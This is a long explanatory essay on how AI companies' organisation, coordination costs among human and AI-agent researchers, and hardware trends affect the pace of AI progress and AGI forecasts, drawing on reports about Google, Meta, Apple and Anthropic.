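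*Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites four anonymous insiders who attributed Google's lag to lingering structural problems and said bureaucracy made it slower to release models than its rivals. Two of them said scarce compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left too few resources for important areas such as coding. Google declined to comment on these claims.

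Google's coding tools fit Conway's law better than its models do. Digital Trends' *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and other teams had overlapping AI coding projects. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic's Claude Code amid internal challenges* summarises an earlier Bloomberg report that coding features were scattered across several tools with different names. Many DeepMind employees had access to Anthropic's competing tool. Google has since been combining its own tools under one platform, Antigravity.

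In August 2026 Google reorganised again. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, and Kavukcuoglu got the final say on major decisions. Dean and three other senior figures left to found the company Discovery Loop, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). Eight weeks later, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 53 points on an index that combines many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a revised version of the index.

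The August reorganisation probably deserves little of the credit. Eight weeks is a short time to develop a leading model, and Hassabis was already praising progress on Gemini 4 when he stepped aside. Kavukcuoglu had also overseen model development for more than a year. The 2023 merger does not explain the pattern either, since the merged laboratory had both the success of Gemini 3 and the long delay after it.

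There are at least three other explanations for the delay:

- **Talent.** Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), which relays an Axios report, adds that current and former employees blamed low morale, partly over a military contract. Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.
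- **Strategy.** Kavukcuoglu said that Google "took a little bit of a step back" and concentrated on its smaller, faster Flash models, according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. A DeepMind employee told Axios that coding agents had not been a priority while Google was defending its search business against ChatGPT.
- **Compute.** DeepMind and the cloud division were competing for a limited supply of Google's own AI chips.

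These explanations overlap with the structural one. A shortage of chips forces a company to choose between projects, and the company's structure determines who chooses. A company with a single product would have had fewer competing requests for chips, but it would also have lacked Google's revenue from search and advertising.

### Meta

Meta appears to have reorganised in the opposite direction. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI research, model and product teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new laboratory for the next generation of models. He also made Alexandr Wang, the former head of a data-labelling company, Meta's first chief AI officer, according to the memo announcing the changes, which Fortune (2025) obtained.

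Seven weeks later Wang split the division into four teams, for large language models, long-term research, products and infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence*. Wang also dissolved a group called AGI Foundations. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* called the split the latest in a string of restructurings over six months.

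Google merged two groups and Meta split one, but both companies said the change would speed up their work. Both also put their largest models under one team. Meta separated that team from products and long-term research, so the split did not divide its compute for building models into four equal parts.

Reports from the time are vague about what was wrong with the old structure. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) described an attempt to get more out of recent hires who had cost Meta billions of dollars. BTW Media, a minor outlet, linked the change to the strain of rapid hiring and to disappointing models. Neither explains how the old team boundaries might have made the models worse.

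Meta's models have since become competitive without taking the lead. According to Bloomberg's sources, they were better at coding in July 2026 than any model Google had released. By late October, Meta's Muse Wonder was nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder scored higher on a test of office-style knowledge work, with 1,659 points to Gemini's 1,609.

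Meta changed its structure, leadership and staff at almost the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changes helped. Its strategy may also matter. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly wanted better products and more advertising revenue, and saw superintelligent models as a way to get them. Meta may therefore have less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to pay for the very best model.

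### Apple

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use personal information and carry out tasks across apps. In March 2025, it postponed the release. Apple also moved responsibility for Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of its Vision Pro headset.

The reorganisation suggests that Apple's managers saw an organisational problem, but Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, gave a technical explanation. He said the first design could not reach the quality Apple wanted, so the company had to switch to a second. Both explanations could be true, because a new manager cannot quickly fix a design that is hard to change, as Verraes argued about ordinary software.

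In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next generation of models on Gemini. A company that fails to develop a competitive model can buy access to one, though it then depends on a supplier that may also be a rival.

### When a company's limit becomes the field's

A badly organised company can fall behind without holding back the field, because companies with different structures carry on. While Google was struggling to follow Gemini 3, Anthropic released its Mythos models and OpenAI released GPT-6. The late October 2026 scores in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggest that little depended on any one company.

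| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 |

The best score would have been one point lower without Google and still at least 50 without the top three companies. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 and came third.

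This subtraction understates what a leading company contributes, because companies build on each other's ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, which all these companies use. If a company that produced many such ideas became badly organised, its rivals might also slow down some years later.

The larger danger is that every company stalls for the same reason. Suppose each of five leading developers has a 30% chance of being stalled by its structure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five stall together is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five have the same structure and it fails in the same circumstances, the chance is 30%, and adding more companies of the same type would not reduce it.

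High costs could cause this by keeping out new kinds of organisation. Few new groups could match Anthropic's spending of roughly $40 billion a year on compute. Newcomers may also depend on established companies. Discovery Loop, for instance, will get computing capacity from Google, one of its founding investors. Still, some outsiders are close to the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat both Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder on the knowledge-work test.

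A shared research approach is a more serious risk, because companies have good reasons to adopt one. Kavukcuoglu says that ten years ago AI research was mostly exploration and how a team was organised mattered less, whereas building a modern model requires one focused operation. The drawbacks of splitting compute support this view. But when a company puts most of its chips into one large model, fewer remain for ideas that might replace it. One of Gemini's leaders expected AI models to have much more varied and "organic" structures by now, but says today's mixture-of-experts models are all very similar.

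Google's recent changes may have narrowed its research further. Reuters' sources said that some staff under the leaders who left in August had been unusually free to work on projects unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects. If every large laboratory cut back in the same way, they could all miss an advance that required a different approach, much as established makers of lithography machines struggled with new designs. A small laboratory might find it first, unless it worked only at a scale that small laboratories could not afford.

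That would slow the field, perhaps for years. It would halt the field only if the large companies also kept funding the old approach after it stopped producing better models. Google and Meta have both reorganised repeatedly after much smaller disappointments.

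## What coordination costs do to AI research

Coordination cost is the time and effort that people or agents on a joint task spend keeping their work consistent. It usually rises as a laboratory grows, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research. AI companies now add AI agents by the thousand, and how much progress this brings depends on how large the coordination cost is and whether it applies to agents too.

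### Why twice the staff do less than twice the work

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that a project's cost is proportional to people multiplied by months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a task and do it without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. Software developers need to talk, and a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels of communication. Ten people have 45 channels, and 100 people have 4,950. Someone also has to train each newcomer.

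Brooks gave the example of a job planned for three people over four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the other two complete two person-months of work and seven remain. If dividing the work again and testing it more thoroughly add three person-months, the five people finish at the end of the fifth month, when the original three would have finished anyway. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

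As a group grows, communication can use up its members' time. In a simple model where every pair of people communicates, and each channel takes 1% of both people's time, ten people do the work of 9.1 people who never need to talk. Output peaks at about 50 people, who do the work of 25.5. In a group of 100, everyone spends 99% of their time communicating, and the group achieves as much as one person working alone.

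Real organisations avoid this by forming teams. If 100 people split into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 channels instead of 4,950. The group then does the work of about 90 people. The drawback, as Conway described, is that members of different teams can no longer easily connect their parts of the design.

Some work also has to happen in order, however well people communicate. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, made this point about computers with several processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers then ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and they seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but would probably not cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. His paper contains no equation, but the usual form of Amdahl's law is

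**speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)**

where p is the share of the work that n workers can divide between them. Saylor Academy gives an example in which p is 95%. If the whole job takes one worker 20 hours, one of those hours is impossible to share, so the speedup can never exceed 20.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. In a 2007 note printed with Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential share of the work becomes negligible when the problem grows along with the machine. Similarly, a laboratory with 100 times as many researchers could run many more experiments at once instead of trying to finish one project sooner. Running more experiments at once helps less when researchers need the result of one to choose the next.

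Economists often combine all these losses in a single exponent. If research output grows as L^0.5, where L is the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers produce only about 3.2 times as much output, a shortfall called the parallelisation penalty.

| Researchers | Possible channels | Output if each channel takes 1% of both people's time | Speedup if 95% of the work can be shared | Output if it grows as L^0.5 |
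|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1× | 6.9× | 3.2× |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5× | 14.5× | 7.1× |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1× | 16.8× | 10× |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | none | 19.6× | 31.6× |

The exponent gives the lowest output for a group of 50 and the highest for a group of 1,000. It puts no ceiling on output, so a forecaster who uses it assumes that a laboratory can always find a use for more people.

Making researchers faster avoids most of these losses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) argues that multiplying the number of staff is much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor. It estimates that the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to staff speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, which is the CES function with an elasticity of 1. If having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to making staff 3.2 times as fast,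 algorithmic research speeds up 1.9-fold on the same chips. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would speed up about 1.6-fold. The exponents are guesses, and over the range Redwood considers plausible, the overall speed-up varies from 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

### More researchers for every doubling

The chip industry has sustained Moore's law for decades by adding researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell sharply in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

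If 1,000 researchers could once double density in two years, it later took 18,000 to double it in the same time. If the pace is proportional to the number of researchers, the original 1,000 would have needed 36 years.

That assumption leaves out the parallelisation penalty, which could explain part of the result. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers do only 4.2 times as much effective research, so doubling density had become 4.2 times as hard, not 18 times. In AI, better coordination would recover some of the productivity lost as the workforce grows, but it would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

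Transistor density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring. The general lesson from Bloom and colleagues is that steady progress needs steadily growing effort. AI companies can start new agents far more quickly than chipmakers could train engineers, so they may be able to keep increasing their effort for some time.

### Large and small teams

Large groups could also do different kinds of research from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new directions, while large teams develop existing ones. If so, an AI industry made up of a few huge laboratories might keep improving its current methods and miss new ones.

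They used a measure called the disruption index. Later papers either cite a work alone (A), cite it together with something from its reference list (B), or cite only something from its reference list (C). The index is

**disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)**

The disruption score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later researchers stopped citing what came before. In a 2017 draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained in comparisons of the same scientists in teams of different sizes, controlling for topic. But the pattern did not hold consistently in computing and engineering. The data left out conference proceedings, where much of the important work in those fields appears, as it does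 in AI.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result for papers comes mostly from the formula. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list lowers the score. For example, a paper with A = 6, B = 4 and C = 10 scores 0.1. If its reference list were longer, two of the six papers that cited it but none of its references might also cite one of the added references, and 20 other papers might cite the added references but not the paper itself. A would then be 4, B would be 6 and C would be 30, so the score would drop to −0.05, although the paper's contribution would not have changed.

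When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of every size had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size. They then designed a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It ranks a recognised breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94–98% of the time, depending on which prize or list defines a breakthrough, compared with 26–79% for the standard index. The average score on the new measure rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

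Large teams may have more money or choose different topics, so Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people makes research more disruptive. They tested only papers, so the results for patents and software could still be right. Even so, the 2019 finding is now weak evidence that large AI laboratories will struggle to produce new ideas.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026 Anthropic had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A group that size has about 450 million possible communication channels between pairs of agents, though most of the agents presumably work on separate tasks and never need to communicate.

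Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use on its own, and Anthropic found no area of its research where that happens. The company based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages.

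The 26% figure describes who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Redwood Research notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less valuable than staff who work ten times as fast. Agents may take over tasks that took people little time, and people still have to understand what the agents did.

The same problem arises with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code per person. In a July 2026 METR note, Kwa estimated what the increase implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and still do everything else at the old speed, and the elasticity between code and other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Research also depends on compute, so Kwa applied the exponent of 0.55 to this figure and got a 1.8-fold increase in the speed of AI research.

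AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, code written with AI was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long. The right-hand column below uses Kwa's central figure of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". The bottom row applies Redwood's estimate that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms.

| Measure | Counting every line equally | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
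|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8× | 4.4× |
| Output per researcher | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Speed of AI research | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.5× | 1.3× |

Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa mentions METR staff who use AI to build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which is too pessimistic. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR later found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the agents speed up progress substantially, but by far less than eightfold.

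### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can measure coordination costs by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team. To make the test fair, they must give both the same amount of computation, since a team that generates five times as much text might do better for that reason alone.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared 260 configurations of AI agents. The results depended heavily on whether agents could divide the task. On web navigation, where agents could follow several leads at once, a team without a leader did 9.2% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step restricts the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a version of the study with 180 configurations, in which teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better on tasks that were easy to divide.

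Part of the problem is that agents in a team have to split a token budget. If five agents share 100,000 tokens equally, each has 20,000 and uses some of those for messages to the others. An agent may then have too few left to finish a complicated step. Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, more tasks will pass that threshold, so teams may become useful mainly for the hardest problems.

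*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from many experiments. Its averages are slightly unfavourable to teams.

| What the team competed against | Comparisons | Team's average result | Share in which the team did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answering once | 358 | 3.2 points worse | 37% |
| One agent making several attempts | 360 | 5.1 points worse | 24% |
| One agent with equal thinking or iterations | 114 | 1.2 points worse | not given |

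Half of the comparisons in the top row come from a single study, and the difference in that row shrinks to one point if every study counts equally. One of the pooled experiments shows that a team can appear stronger because the single agent is handicapped. With 100 tokens for thinking, the single agent had to cut its reasoning short, and teams did 7.7 points better. With 500 or more, the single agent was ahead by 1 to 3.5 points.

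Larger teams of agents did much worse when each agent held only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the data for a problem among agents and compares their success rate with that of a single agent that has all the data. The coordination cost is the fraction of the single agent's success rate that the team loses, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a coordination cost of 25%. Teams of two lost 15–49%, while teams of fifty lost 80–100% on the harder tasks. The teams of fifty also communicated more sparsely than small teams, even though they needed to exchange more information. Big organisations face a similar problem, since nobody in them knows everything. But Silo-Bench's problems are small enough for one agent to handle, and larger problems may require a team.

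*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) pairs models on tasks that each could do alone, so task difficulty can't explain the coordination cost. It reports that this cost varies too much in structure for a single number to describe it.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The teams often gained very little over single agents. They failed in 14 ways, such as having unclear roles, not passing information to the agent that needed it, and stopping before the work was finished. A human project manager would recognise many of these problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites failure rates of 41–87% from the same research and attributes most failures to coordination, not to the ability of the underlying models. Better instructions alone did not fix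 these failures.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared set-ups that should have performed equally well on a customer-service test and found gaps ranging from −3 to +18 percentage points. A reported gain of a few points from a new team design may therefore be due to chance. The heavy losses on planning tasks and in teams of fifty are harder to explain this way.

### What agents change

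Tests with equal computation are relevant to a company that is short of chips, but a company in a hurry may prefer to use more computation and finish sooner. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week.

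The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. A single agent would have needed more than a month to work that long. However, Anthropic compares the group with people, not with a single agent given the same 800 hours, so the result does not show how much sharing helped. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A problem with a clear score is about the easiest kind to divide among agents, because each one can tell whether an idea worked without asking anyone.

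Agents almost entirely avoid one of the delays Brooks described. A company can copy an agent along with everything it knows about a project, so no experienced colleague has to spend a month training it. Agents can also read each other's full notes much faster than people can, but this still uses tokens, and the number of tokens grows with the number of agents.

Copies are also likely to duplicate each other's work. If ten agents each pick one of ten equally promising ideas at random, they will try only 6.5 different ideas on average, so about a third of their work will be duplication. Copies probably do worse than this, since they tend to favour the same ideas. A shared list of who is doing what would prevent the duplication but require more coordination.

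Mistakes can also spread through a group of agents. According to *SPD-RAG*, Kim and colleagues found that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work. But if everything has to pass through one coordinator, the other agents may have to wait.

People at AI companies often check the work of AI agents. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Amdahl's law gives an idea of the effect. A project might need 80 hours of coding and experiments and 20 hours of human direction and review. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

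Companies can raise this limit by automating some of the review. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, which would still leave people with many to catch. The company has automated much more of its safety monitoring. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that only about 50 reach a human reviewer. This filtering saves reviewers time, but they are unlikely to see anything it misses.

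### Slower returns or a halt

Coordination costs make each additional researcher or agent less valuable, but they don't stop a company from benefiting from other improvements. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year and that this alone raises the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year. A company whose extra agents achieved nothing could still speed up from compute growth alone, at least until it could no longer get more chips.

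If nobody could share out or automate human judgement, the need for it would limit the speed of research without halting it, as a fixed supply of compute for experiments might. Progress would fall close to zero only if ideas also kept getting harder to find.

Human judgement may become less of a bottleneck. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done instead. A second model, which could see how each session turned out, rated the AI's suggestion above the researchers' choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The test favours the AI because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when people had chosen badly, but the results suggest that the part of research only people can do is still shrinking.

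If research effort in AI stayed constant, progress would probably slow gradually. The number of researchers working to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. If the chip industry had frozen its research effort when a doubling took two years, the eleventh doubling from then would have taken about eight and a half years, and the twenty-first 36 years. Nobody knows whether ideas in AI get harder to find at the same rate.

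## How forecasts use hardware trends

Many forecasters have predicted when AGI will arrive by estimating how much effective compute would be enough to train it, then projecting the year when a developer could afford that much. In these forecasts, better hardware brings AGI closer by lowering the price of compute. By late 2026, some leading forecasters were relying more on how much AI speeds up AI research.

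### Working out a date

The supply side of such a forecast multiplies three terms:

**affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a developer spends $100 million on its largest training run and gets 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that AGI needs a million times as much effective compute, an invented figure because nobody knows the real one. Finally, suppose that each year spending doubles, algorithms become three times as efficient, and price-performance grows 1.4-fold. The price-performance rate matches the doubling time of 2.07 years that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found for GPUs used in machine-learning research.

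Effective compute then grows 2 × 3 × 1.4 = 8.4-fold a year and reaches the requirement after 6.5 years, in mid-2033. If price-performance stays at its 2026 level, effective compute grows only sixfold a year and reaches the requirement about 15 months later, in September 2034. The training run then costs $21 billion instead of $9 billion.

The delay is short because spending and algorithmic efficiency keep growing. Suppose instead that spending on a run cannot exceed $100 billion and that algorithms can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2026.

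| Effective compute needed, relative to 2026 | Wait if price-performance improves | Wait if it is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 million× | 6.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 100 million× | 8.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 billion× | 13.7 years | never |
| 1 trillion× | 27.4 years | never |

If hardware stopped improving, effective compute could still grow 100 million-fold, but no further. The freeze would prevent AGI if AGI needs more compute than that, and otherwise would only delay it. Forecasters know less about how much compute AGI needs than about any other input to their forecasts.

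### Ceilings in the main models

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute it would require from comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. Her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

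Each of Cotra's three supply terms grows exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out her figures. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Spending can rise to about 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude.

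Even without any levelling off, a millionfold gain would take 50 years at Cotra's rate, so the hardware ceiling has little effect on forecasts for the next decade or two. Cotra also did not rely mainly on smaller transistors. She suggested how compute could become about 144 times cheaper in 20 years:

- Transistors become 3 times as efficient.
- Chip designs suited to AI bring a factor of 6.
- Chipmakers spread their research costs over more years, for a factor of 2.
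- Buyers spread the price of each chip over more years, for another factor of 2.
- Larger-scale production and closer optimisation bring a final factor of 2.

The last three gains multiply to a factor of eight, and they come largely from chip designs changing less often. Compute could therefore keep getting cheaper for some time after chips stop getting faster.

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later measurements. Her estimates of hardware prices and spending were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and the error on algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a multiplicative scale. The faster rate cuts the time needed for effective compute to grow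 by twelve orders of magnitude from 22 years to 12. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the predicted AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The price of compute stayed close to Cotra's projection in Bio Anchors even as transistor scaling slowed. This weakens the blogger nostalgebraist's objection that Bio Anchors mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. A better criticism is that Cotra used single guesses instead of ranges for her supply terms, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

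Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, uses ranges for nearly every quantity. Epoch AI used a scaling law, instead of biology, to estimate how much compute a language model would need before people could no longer reliably tell its work from an expert's over a text about as long as a scientific paper. Other methods may reach the same ability with less compute, so Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound and shifted it downwards.

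Spending and algorithmic progress approach their limits gradually:

**capped value = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))**

Here v is the value the trend would reach without a limit, and L is the limit. If L is 100, a trend value of 10 becomes 9.5, a value of 100 becomes 63, and a value of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 100.

The hardware term starts from Epoch AI's projection of GPU speeds, which levels off in the 2030s, and adds gains of up to 250-fold from specialised designs. Low-precision arithmetic has already provided some of those gains.

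Epoch AI also accounted for how long buyers keep their chips:

**useful life in years = 1.2 / (yearly growth in chip speed + 0.1)**

Buyers replace chips after three years if chips improve by 30% a year, but keep them for twelve if improvement stops. Over that longer life, each dollar buys four times as much calculation, about the same gain as four years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year. This overstates the gain because the formula leaves out electricity and breakdowns, but a freeze would still give companies less reason to replace working chips.

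The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The second half of the century adds only six percentage points because most of the model's terms have nearly stopped growing by 2050. Ceilings barely affect the median date, but they largely determine the chance that transformative AI takes a very long time or never comes. Epoch AI presents these numbers as what past trends imply, not as its overall view.

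Both models project hardware progress from past trends, regardless of the economy. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), hardware progress depends on investment. The model has a hypothetical planner who divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips and data centres, research on hardware and software, and other capital. More effective compute automates more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Users can set ceilings on hardware and software efficiency. The model includes energy limits and the heat that very large amounts of computation would release. Expanding too quickly costs extra because factories and data centres take time to build.

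In a model such as *GATE*, a hardware ceiling makes each dollar spent on chips less productive, which slows automation and leaves less to reinvest. But it also removes the reason to fund hardware research, so the planner can move that money to software or more chips. *GATE* is better for comparing such scenarios than for predicting dates, because it leaves out shortages of training data and uses one number for algorithmic progress at every scale, although some improvements work only in large models.

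### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Hardware plays a much larger role in the most pessimistic of the detailed forecasts. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival of AGI into ten steps, estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, had written his doctoral thesis on ways around the 60-millivolt limit that keeps transistor voltages from falling.

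| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
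| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability to the AI becoming cheap enough to run. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged 2023 hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to gain at most two within 15 years, which is not enough for most of the range of possible computing needs.

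The fifth step depends on the same unknown. If AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, making them would be easy, but making a billion would be nearly impossible. Even if both hardware steps were certain to succeed, the overall probability would rise only to 5.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a contest that defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to include physical work and to require large-scale deployment. They noted that an expensive superhuman AI would not count. Removing the steps on running costs, robots and mass production from their estimate leaves a probability of about 9%, more than 20 times the headline figure. The headline figure is therefore mainly an estimate of whether AGI will be cheap and widespread, and much less of whether anyone will build it.

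Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten figures have the same product as ten steps at 58% each. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. The multiplication is valid if every figure assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. They said theirs did, and that they had assumed much faster construction of factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect.

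It is hard to do this consistently. In a world that already has cheap AGI that learns faster than people, robots would presumably be easier to design, and there would be a strong reason to build more chip factories. If the ten figures were instead separate guesses about the world in general, the chance of all ten succeeding could be as high as the smallest figure, 16%. The true effect of dependence is probably somewhere between these extremes.

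The hardware assumption has held up since 2023. If compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, it rises 90-fold in 15 years, close to the assumed two orders of magnitude. The brain comparison now looks less useful. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic would take 25,000 Rubin chips, but the Claude agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety in 2026 cost $22.50 an hour in compute, enough to pay for only a tiny fraction of those chips.

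Those agents cannot do nearly all human work, so the forecast could still be right. But 16% now seems too low for the cost step. Raising it to 60% and leaving the other estimates unchanged gives an overall probability of 1.5%. A much higher figure would also require rejecting several of the other estimates or using a less demanding definition.

### Forecasts based on the speed of AI research

None of the forecasts described so far requires measuring how much AI contributes to its own development. Such measurements became available in 2026, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project began basing its forecasts on them.

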